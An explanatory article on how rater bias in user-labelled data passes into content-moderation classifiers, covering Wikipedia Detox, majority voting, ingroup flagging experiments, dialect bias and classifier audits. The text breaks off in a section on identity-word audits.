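# Bias in moderation classifiers trained on user-labelled data, and methods for reducing it

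## How people's labels become a moderation model

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform stay up, which come down, and which get a warning or a lower place in the feed. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so software does much of the sorting. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish software that matches uploads against a database of known material, such as a terrorist video, from software that predicts whether a new post belongs to a category like hate speech or spam. A program that makes such predictions is called a classifier. The earliest classifiers looked for words on a blacklist. Developers now train most classifiers, which means they collect posts that people have already judged and adjust the program until its output resembles those judgements.

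Each of those judgements is a user label, and the person who gives it is a rater ("annotator" in most of the research). The rater may be a user reporting a post, a volunteer deleting it or a paid worker scoring it. When raters share a bias, the classifier can learn it along with the moderation rule and then apply both to every post on the site.

### One comment, from talk page to verdict

The Wikipedia Detox project, which published its data and methods, partly gave rise to Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the methods step by step.

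The comments come from talk pages, where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles or write to one another. English Wikipedia had 63 million such comments from 2004 to 2015, so the team had to choose which ones people would read. About 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 were personal attacks, too few for a program to learn from, so the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. Raters judged 16.9% of these added comments to be attacks.

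The raters were workers on Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each took a ten-question test, and the team dropped anyone who scored below 70%, about 2% of the workers. For each comment, at least ten of the remaining workers answered the question ["Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?"](#) The team tried several wordings and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters.

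A companion question asked about toxicity, which has since become the usual target of moderation classifiers. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces its five-point scale. A "very toxic" comment was hateful, aggressive or disrespectful and very likely to make the reader leave the discussion. A "toxic" one was rude or unreasonable and somewhat likely to do so. "Neither" was the midpoint, and the two grades above it were for healthy contributions, polite or helpful enough to make the reader want to stay. The scale is about the reader's own reaction and does not mention Wikipedia's rules. The published dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains more than 100,000 comments with these ratings.

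Suppose seven of ten workers call a comment an attack. Their answers must then be combined into one training label, a step called aggregation. Under majority vote the label is "attack", as if all ten had agreed. A soft label keeps the split, 0.7 to 0.3. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways and found that soft labels produced slightly better ones, even at predicting the majority's answer. Voting has still remained the usual method. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra raters and nine threw out the contested posts.

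The team then trained a small neural network to predict the label from the characters in the comment, without information about who wrote it or what came before it in the thread. The network gives any text a score from 0 to 1. Because it was trained on soft labels, the score estimates the share of raters who would call the text an attack. The team counted comments as attacks if they scored above 0.425, the threshold at which wrongly marked comments and missed attacks balance. They only wanted to count attacks, but a platform could use the same method to automate removal. With that threshold, it would remove a comment scoring 0.43 and keep one scoring 0.42.

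### What the raters were asked

Crowd workers judge what the researchers send them, but most other raters choose what to rate, and often nobody has asked them a question.

A flag is a user's report that a post breaks the rules, sometimes with a reason chosen from a menu. Flags don't record what the user thought of the posts they scrolled past, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a post is acceptable. Ratings are a little more informative because users can answer yes or no to a question such as "Is this helpful?", though they still choose whether to answer.

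Volunteer moderators produce labels as a by-product of their work. Android Authority reported that, according to Reddit's support page, the site's harassment filter is a large language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's enforcement teams and internal tools removed. Its training data may therefore include decisions by earlier software. Wikipedia editors produce similar labels when they revert, or undo, each other's edits. In a test of a revert-risk model on about 3.4 million German edits, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, a prediction counts as correct when an editor did revert the edit. The label is the same whether that editor was removing vandalism or disliked a newcomer's prose.

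The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 raters at random into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.20 (kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect). Raters given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.78. The third group, asked whether a post met "the criteria for hate speech" and given only a short definition, agreed 72.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.15, so these raters seem to have relied on their own views. Workers using the Detox toxicity scale probably did the same, since its definitions were only about a line long.

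### When voting helps and when it hurts

Some disagreement is plain error, such as when a worker misreads a line or clicks the wrong box. Errors that do not depend on who wrote the post or who is labelling it are random label noise, and they tend to cancel out when many people label the same post. Rater bias is a systematic tendency, in one rater or a group, to judge some posts more harshly or leniently than the stated rule requires or a chosen reference group would, and it may not cancel out. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that the prevailing practice treats disagreement as noise to be removed by voting or statistical inference.

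For example, three raters might independently judge a harmless post in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. If each rater wrongly marks it toxic with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.3, that is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%.

| Chance that one rater errs | Majority of 3 errs | Majority of 11 errs |
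|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | about 8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | about 75% |

Taking the majority vote of several raters' labels reduces a bias that appears in fewer than half of their judgements, but amplifies one that appears in more than half. If 60% of judgements show a bias, adding more raters makes the labels worse, because the majority becomes more likely to show it too.

The average can be 60% even if some annotators usually read the dialect correctly. This happens, for example, if three quarters of the pool mark such posts 75% of the time and the remaining quarter mark them only 15% of the time. That quarter is outvoted on most posts, and the final label doesn't record their disagreement. Majority voting can also make labels too lenient. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which still describes majority voting as standard practice, reports samples that certain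 demographic groups considered harmful but that a model trained on majority labels would not learn to catch.

The assumption that raters make errors independently is also optimistic. Suppose half of the dialect posts contain a phrase that misleads 60% of raters, while the other half mislead nobody. The average rater is then wrong 30% of the time. Although that rate appears safe in the table, a majority vote of three raters gets 64.8% of the posts with the phrase wrong, or 32.4% of all the dialect posts, which is slightly worse than asking one rater.

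Which row describes a real dataset depends on who the raters were, and there is often little record of that. Wulczyn and colleagues had 4,053 raters and conceded that they knew little about them. Binns and colleagues reported that 55.6% of the Detox workers were male and 28.6% female, with the rest unreported or other. On the blog Jungle Light Speed, Rob (2017) answered a critic's complaint that the pool also leaned towards non-native English speakers by saying that anyone could compare the groups' ratings to test whether this mattered. Most datasets lack the demographic information needed for such a comparison. Wang and colleagues found no rater demographics for 78 of their 135 datasets, and any mention of political leanings for only three.

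Agreement scores do not measure bias. The Detox personal-attack labels scored 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A higher score could have come from less noise or from more raters sharing the same bias.

### Skew from the sample and the base model

A classifier can treat a group unfairly even when every rater judged every post correctly. Early classifiers trained on the Detox comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) traces such errors to imbalances in the training data. If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of an insult.

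Collectors often create such imbalances on purpose, because abuse is rare. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets. Teams that want thousands of examples therefore search for them, and 73 of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey used keywords or hashtags. Searching for a slur returns mostly abuse, and may miss friendly uses of the word among the people it describes. Detox drew on blocked users instead, so its data reflects any leanings Wikipedia's administrators had in choosing whom to block.

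Bias also comes from the base model. The Detox team trained its model from scratch, but many developers now start with a language model already trained on a large body of web text. Garg and colleagues describe how such models learn stereotyped associations that are common online. Training on moderation labels then adjusts a model that already links some groups with hostility.

These causes need different fixes. Replacing the raters leaves an unbalanced sample as it was, and raters will interpret a dialect the same way even after the sample is balanced. To isolate rater bias, an experimenter has to keep the posts and the base model the same and change only who labels the posts.

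### Error rates and the standard behind them

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a classifier marks as violating. The false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it fails to mark. At its threshold, the Detox attack classifier had a false positive rate of 0.34% and a false negative rate of 37%. Out of 100,000 random comments, roughly 900 are attacks. The classifier catches about 570 of them, misses about 330, and wrongly marks about 340 acceptable comments. More than a third of the comments it marks are therefore acceptable, despite the low false positive rate.

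An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. If speakers of one dialect wrote 5,000 of those comments, nearly all acceptable, and 100 of the 340 wrongly marked comments were theirs, their false positive rate would be about 2%, against roughly 0.25% for everyone else. The overall rate would still be 0.34%. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) describes this gap between groups as one of the most common measures of unfairness in a classifier. A gap in false negative rates also matters because it leaves one group less protected from abuse.

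All these figures depend on a standard of what is acceptable, as does any claim that a rater or classifier is biased. In the Detox test, the standard was the majority view of the same pool of raters. This is a serious limitation, because if the pool wrongly marks most harmless AAE posts as unacceptable, a classifier that removes them scores as accurate and its measured false positive rate stays low. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral, because people dispute the bounds of acceptable speech.

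For a platform with a written policy, that policy is the obvious standard for labelling. Röttger and colleagues note that social media companies need classifiers that apply their own rules consistently, and that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even rules of that length leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement. A rule can also be unfair even when raters follow it perfectly. Experts can interpret rules better than untrained workers, but someone has to decide who counts as an expert. One research team recruited feminist activists alongside crowd workers, and choosing different experts could have changed the standard.

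The people a post targets may recognise abuse, or a harmless in-group joke, that others miss. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites work from 2023 arguing that majority vote may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority among the raters. Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another, so a standard based on their judgement still needs a rule for combining their answers.

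The remaining option is to consult the whole user base, which has democratic appeal but is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens if not hundreds of raters for each post. The Detox team used ten, and acknowledged that crowd workers might read a personal attack differently from Wikipedia's own community. Even a perfect sample of users could still produce labels biased against a dialect that only a tenth of them speak. If most of the other users find the dialect rude, the majority will label it toxic, and this standard treats the majority's label as correct.

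## Experiments on how people label and report posts

An experimenter can test for bias without deciding what counts as acceptable by showing people the same insult aimed at different groups. If people report it more often when it targets their own group, they are biased under any rule that treats the groups alike.

### The same insult aimed at either side

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five experiments and registered their analysis plan for each in advance. Participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. In the first experiment, 316 US adults (161 Democrats and 155 Republicans) read a short news article about the coming presidential election, then scrolled through 48 comments. Some participants saw comments directed at Democrats, and others saw the same comments directed at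 Republicans. Half of the comments were abusive, including calls for violence and comparisons with vermin. The rest were mild criticism, such as that the party focused on the wrong issues. Participants could click a flag icon under any comment that they found offensive and would normally want to report.

Participants flagged 47.1% of the abuse but only 1.3% of the criticism. They flagged abuse of their own party more often than abuse of the other, but the whole gap came from Republicans, who flagged 54.9% of the abuse of Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse of Democrats. Democrats flagged 46.1% and 45.6%. This difference between the parties may not last, because a Democrat was president at the time and the researchers could not rule out that the news article favoured one side. They found no consistent left-right pattern on the other topics (vaccination, climate change and abortion). The table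 gives the share of comments that participants flagged.

| Topic | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one target per feed | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

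The paper's main finding is that participants were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side, but those percentages compare odds rather than flag rates. In the politics experiment, the flag rate was 50.5% for abuse of a participant's own party and 43.8% for abuse of the other party, which gives an odds ratio of 1.31. The flag rate for abuse of participants' own side was 15% higher in that experiment, and 7% to 22% higher across all five experiments.

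For mild criticism the gap is only a few percentage points, but it is much larger in proportion. In the climate experiment, participants flagged criticism of their own side about nine times as often as criticism of the other side. This could matter a lot on a real site if criticism is far more common than abuse. With ten critical comments for every abusive one, and the experiment's flagging rates, criticism would account for 45% of people's flags on comments about their own side and 9% of their flags on comments about the other side. If a classifier were trained on those flags, most of its mislabelled examples would come from people defending their own group.

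Recruiting equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats would not necessarily cancel the bias. At the rates in the politics experiment, an evenly split pool would flag about 50% of the abuse of Republicans and 44% of the abuse of Democrats, because only the Republican raters favoured their own side. Majority voting can also widen a gap when flag rates are near 50%. If raters judged independently and were equally likely to flag any abusive comment about a given party, a majority of 11 Republican raters would flag 63% of the abuse of Republicans and 29% of the abuse of Democrats. The gap would be 34 points, up from 13 for individual judgements.

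The two abortion experiments tested whether seeing abuse of both sides in the same feed changes how people flag it. Both used misogynistic insults aimed at women who supported or opposed abortion rights. The gap in flags on abuse was 11.7 percentage points with one target per feed and 3.8 with both targets in the same feed. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing abuse of both sides reminds people that the other side suffers it too, and that professional moderators, who see abuse of many groups, may therefore be less biased than ordinary users. Participants may instead have noticed the comparison and tried to be consistent. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers recruited for the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to one type of feed.

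### Dialect and the label "offensive"

Dialect is harder to swap than a party name because it affects the whole sentence. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) first examined existing labels in two widely used Twitter datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

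These correlations do not separate the raters' judgement from other influences, such as how the tweets were chosen. The smaller dataset contains tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech word list, which can skew a sample regardless of who labels it. Sap and colleagues checked whether single words explained the pattern by removing the tweets that contained each word in turn. All the correlations held except the one for the label "hateful" in the larger dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing a reclaimed racial slur. They also had to assume that AAE tweets are on average no more toxic than others.

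They then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on unseen tweets. The network trained on the smaller dataset marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had *not* labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The other network wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned ones. The networks went beyond copying the raters' labels, apparently treating the dialect itself as a sign of offence, much as the early Detox classifiers treated the word "gay". Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the first network was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of White-aligned ones.

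The bias carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, both networks gave AAE tweets about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive. In a collection from users who had reported their race in a survey, the network trained on the smaller dataset gave tweets by African Americans about 1.5 times the probability for tweets by white users. Perspective API showed a weaker pattern in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but in samples from the wider collections the correlations were only about 0.06 with dialect and 0.04 with race. The stronger correlations may therefore be partly due to how the labelled tweets were chosen.

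The researchers gave 1,351 tweets to three groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text gave an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.44 in both other groups. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% with the text alone to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. When the question was whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, only the information about race made a statistically significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

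This is good evidence that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but the instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE and gave examples with the answers filled in. Some of the drop may come from workers following these instructions or not wanting to seem prejudiced. The published averages also pool harmless and abusive AAE tweets, so they cannot show whether workers corrected mistakes or became more lenient towards all AAE tweets, including abusive ones.

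### Beliefs and group membership

About three quarters of the workers in that experiment were white, but a later study gives some reason to doubt that recruiting more Black raters would be a sufficient remedy. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE without swearing, and five contained swearing but were neither anti-Black nor in AAE.

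People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated them as less racist (−0.44), while people who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more racist (0.53). For the AAE posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but under 1% for the AAE posts. Ratings of how *offensive* the AAE posts were had no significant link with any belief and did not differ significantly between Black and white raters.

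In a companion study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives did find AAE posts more offensive and more racist. But these AAE posts could also contain swearing, which conservatives in the 15-post study had rated as more offensive even in posts without AAE. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated slightly more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other raters (0.17). The difference fell just short of significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

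*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) tested on a much larger scale whether members of a targeted group rate comments differently. The study used 25,500 comments from news sites, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. The raters came from three US pools, made up of African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control group belonging to neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, giving 382,500 ratings in all.

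The pools were almost equally likely to call a comment toxic. The control pool's odds of doing so were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, which is not a significant difference, and 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool. Selection may have narrowed all these gaps. Candidates took a 50-question test with explanations of their mistakes, and the recruiting company kept the most accurate, so everyone in the pools had learned and followed the same standard. However, the test left out ambiguous questions about the groups in the study.

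Although the pools' overall averages were similar, they disagreed about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from a targeted group's pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The targeted group's pool gave the higher rating in about half of these cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five ratings. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools with identical views would differ by at least one point on roughly 11% of comments. With a standard deviation of 0.8, they would do so on about 5%. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This is better evidence of a real difference between the pools, although comments about identity may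 simply be harder to judge.

Newer data show clearer differences, but their direction varies by group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, and higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Letting members of the targeted group decide would therefore remove more posts about Asian people and fewer about the other groups. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that even comparing insiders with outsiders oversimplifies the views of insiders, who may disagree among themselves about slurs and reclaimed words.

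### Sexism labels and the effect of instructions

Labellers' politics can shift their labels in a different direction when the subject changes. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to find misogynistic hate speech in tweets sent to seven public figures. Each worker judged 15 tweets as hateful or not, then another 15 using five categories of hate speech plus "not hate speech". The researchers compared the answers with labels agreed by three members of their team, one of them a legal expert. Those three had marked 50 of the 140 tweets as hateful.

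Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels 70.3% of the time in the yes-or-no task, compared with 57.5% for centrists and 62.6% for right-leaning workers. Right-leaning workers called 41.5% of tweets hateful, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers, so their errors did not come mainly from tolerating abuse. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, also marked more tweets as hateful and agreed less with the experts. Men and women were about equally accurate, although women marked more tweets as hateful in the yes-or-no task.

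These accuracy scores are low. Someone who marked every tweet "not hate speech" would have agreed with the experts 64% of the time, more often than the average centrist or right-leaning worker did. Agreement among the workers was also very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15. Some of the apparent political difference may therefore reflect differences in how carefully people worked.

The longer list of categories affected labels at least as much as workers' politics did. Given five categories for hateful tweets and one for tweets that were not hateful, left-leaning workers marked 45.4% as hateful and right-leaning workers 68.1%. However, every worker did the tasks in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Agreement barely improved, whereas detailed guidelines raised it sharply in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The workers here had only a list of categories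 with two examples each, which is much less guidance than a full set of rules.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled. Most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions, largely because whoever sets a task can refuse to pay for answers they dislike. One said she did not always agree with a definition of hate speech, but "you follow the rules". Another said his answers could depend on his mood. When instructions were vague, workers relied on their own ideas, often about free speech.

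### How much demographics explain

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to test how far raters' demographics explain their disagreement over sexism labels. It reports that demographics account for only about 8% of the variance in the labels, and that the content of the tweet matters far more. The training data, from the EXIST 2024 research competition, contain 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people who had given their gender, age, ethnicity, education and country.

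The second conclusion is sound, but the 8% does not measure demographics. The authors used a statistical model that separates differences between tweets, between individual raters and between the two languages. It gave these variances of 33.72, 5.54 and 0.30. A model of this type also has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29, for the randomness left in each yes-or-no answer. The calculation behind the reported figure is then:

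(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 92.3%

Differences between tweets account for about 79% of the variance in the model, differences between individual raters for about 13%, and the residual for the remaining 8%. These shares exclude demographic effects, which the model estimates separately. The raters' share therefore shows that people differ in how readily they see sexism, in ways that their age or gender does not capture. Gender and age had no significant effect. Some other group effects were large but hard to interpret. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for white raters, but only 0.06 times as high for raters living in Africa as for those in Europe, and the Black and African-resident groups overlap.

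Other reanalyses also find weak average effects. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined two datasets, one of offensive language and one of hate speech, and found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of the offensive language data had found such effects. The new analysis accounted for each person labelling many posts. Otherwise, a few unusually strict raters can be mistaken for hundreds of independent pieces of evidence about their group. The method also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed weak group differences. Some combinations of rater characteristics and wording did have clear effects. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

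Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reach a more positive conclusion about demographics. They measured polarisation, meaning how far the ratings of a comment form separate clusters instead of spreading around one value, and found that gender and race consistently helped to explain it in four datasets. In the two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, however, some of the polarisation did not fit any possible grouping of the raters. The finding about gender and race need not contradict the other results. If women rate one comment harshly and men rate another harshly, the two groups can have the same average rating even though they disagree about both comments, and the disagreement shows only when each comment is examined separately. Demographics are therefore a poor guide to how strict one rater will be, but they can help to identify the posts on which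 groups disagree.

### From paid raters to platforms and classifiers

Unlike the participants in these experiments, users who report posts are a self-selected minority. Enock and colleagues cite a figure from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that only 20% of internet users in 2023 had reported the last harmful content they came across. Their own participants, who received instructions and a reminder, flagged about half of the abuse. People who report without being asked may be more partisan than average, or more experienced and even-handed.

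What users see also affects what they report. Suppose two parties' supporters are unbiased and receive equal amounts of abuse, but each side mostly sees attacks on itself, and one side's supporters report twice as often. The platform will then get about twice as many reports of attacks on that side. An experiment that shows everyone the same feed removes this source of skew. Platform records can capture it, but they rarely contain the same insult aimed at two targets, so it is harder to isolate personal bias in them.

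Different labels may still produce similar classifiers. If two groups disagree about posts with nothing in common, training may average out the disagreement. If they disagree about a particular word or dialect, the classifier can learn the difference and apply it to posts the raters had not marked, as the networks trained on Twitter data did with African American English (AAE). Even then, a small shift in scores changes the decision only on posts near the removal threshold. Finding out which of these happens requires testing the trained classifiers.

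## Tests of classifiers trained on those labels

Researchers can test whether rater bias reaches a classifier by training copies of it on different groups' labels for the same comments. They can also audit a finished classifier by comparing its errors on posts by or about different groups. An audit can cover a commercial service whose training data is private, but it cannot by itself separate the raters' influence from other causes.

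### Swapping the raters

In 2017, Binns and colleagues trained 30 classifiers on the Wikipedia Detox comments, ten on men's toxicity labels, ten on women's and ten on an even mix. They used only comments that both men and women had rated. For each comment, they averaged ten ratings drawn at random from the chosen group, and the same person's rating could be drawn more than once. The classifiers were simple models that weighted individual words and pairs of words. The researchers then tested every classifier on unseen comments against men's, women's and mixed labels in turn.

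| Classifier trained on | Toxic comments caught, by men's labels | Toxic comments caught, by women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Women's labels | 47% | 43% |

The classifiers' true positive rate, the share of toxic comments they caught, changed by one percentage point when the training labels were changed and by four when the labels they were tested against were changed. Their specificity, the share of acceptable comments they left alone, was similar throughout.

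Both sets of classifiers had more false negatives on women's labels, missing 57% to 58% of the comments that women had rated toxic and 53% to 54% of those that men had. Specificity hardly differed between women's and men's labels, so the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity, hardly differed either. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that both sets could be considered unfair to women because they produce more false positives on women's labels.

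Even that gap may come from random noise in the women's labels rather than different views of toxicity. With about ten raters per comment and nearly twice as many men as women in the pool, a typical comment had only about three women. Ten labels drawn from three women mostly repeat the same few opinions, so the women's labels are noisier and harder to predict. The mixed labels drew on more people, so noise could also explain why the classifiers trained on them caught more toxic comments by all three standards.

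Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, dealt with this problem by using only comments with at least six raters from each group and drawing six from each. They used the Detox personal-attack labels and compared raters by gender, first language, age and education. For each group they trained 20 classifiers from DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, drawing different raters each time. The table gives average F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most attacks and most of the comments it marks are attacks.

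| Training labels from | Tested on own group's labels | Tested on other group's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
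| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

On the mixed labels, the difference between classifiers trained on men's and women's labels was not significant, but the differences by first language, age and education were. For each of those three characteristics, classifiers trained on one group's labels were better at predicting every group's labels. If each group had passed its own standard on to its classifiers, they should have been best at predicting that group's labels. For example, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better (0.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels did (0.786).

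Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers are better at recognising attacks. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did catch more attacks, with little difference in specificity. Native speakers did not agree with one another more than non-native speakers did, so cleaner labels probably don't explain the difference. The very small p-values show only that the differences recur when the same team retrains its classifiers on new draws from the same pool of workers. Another pool might not produce them.

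Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, found a similar lack of own-group advantage when they asked people about fairness instead of toxicity. Raters saw two versions of a comment that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and said whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. The researchers collected 20 judgements from each of 1,000 online workers, added older data, and trained separate classifiers on each demographic group's labels. They scored each classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two possible answers, for which guessing gives 50%.

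Classifiers predicted Republicans' labels about equally well whether they were trained on Democrats' labels (58.8% balanced accuracy) or Republicans' own (58.9%). For raters aged 38 and over, classifiers trained on younger people's labels did better (62.9%) than those trained on the older raters' own (59.1%). Classifiers trained on white raters' labels did better than those trained on non-white raters' labels, whichever group's labels the researchers tested them on.

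This comparison is less controlled than the one by Al Kuwatly and colleagues because the groups supplied different numbers of labels and did not all judge the same pairs. The labels are also each rater's guess at what the average American would think, since much of the older data contained only such guesses. People from different groups may guess similarly even when their own opinions differ. A classifier that is right less than 60% of the time has also learned little about anyone's views, so an own-group advantage is unlikely to show.

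### Stereotypes in labels and in errors

Demographic groups are a rough stand-in for what raters believe. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), measured beliefs directly by asking 857 US adults to rate the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. The same people then labelled 56 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, seven mentioning each group. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. Warmth ratings made no significant difference. These raters seem to have been slightly more protective of groups they respected.

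The researchers then examined 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained raters, who were mostly young, educated liberals. This time they estimated stereotypes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on which other words appear near them in a large body of text, here English Wikipedia. A group had a high competence score if the embedding of its name was close to those of words such as the ones for ability. Posts about groups stereotyped as competent were less likely to have a hate label, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The trained raters may have been more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or those groups may have been the target of more hate on Gab.

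The researchers trained classifiers on these posts 100 times, each time on a different random 80%, and counted errors on the rest. The classifiers produced more false positives on posts about groups stereotyped as less competent. For each one-point rise in the competence score, false positives fell by about 20% in classifiers based on BERT, a language model trained on general text, and by about 14% in those based on RoBERTa, a related model. They fell by 9% in a simpler classifier that counted words and had no earlier training.

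The paper presents this as evidence that classifiers learn social stereotypes, but this part of the study did not vary the raters, and the stereotypes came from Wikipedia. The classifiers may have learned the stereotypes from the raters, but they could also have made the same errors because hateful posts mentioned certain groups more often. The word-counting classifier showed the same pattern without having learned from other text, so the language model cannot be the only cause. The link was stronger in BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that their earlier training may add to the pattern, although they also differ from the simpler classifier in other ways.

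### Measuring bias about identity words

The first audits tested classifiers by swapping the identity words in a sentence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues, who worked on Perspective, filled sentence templates with different identity words to create 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. A template means much the same whichever group it names, so a classifier should give "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" similar scores, but the early Detox classifiers did not.

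The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) because it does not depend on where a platform sets its removal threshold. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

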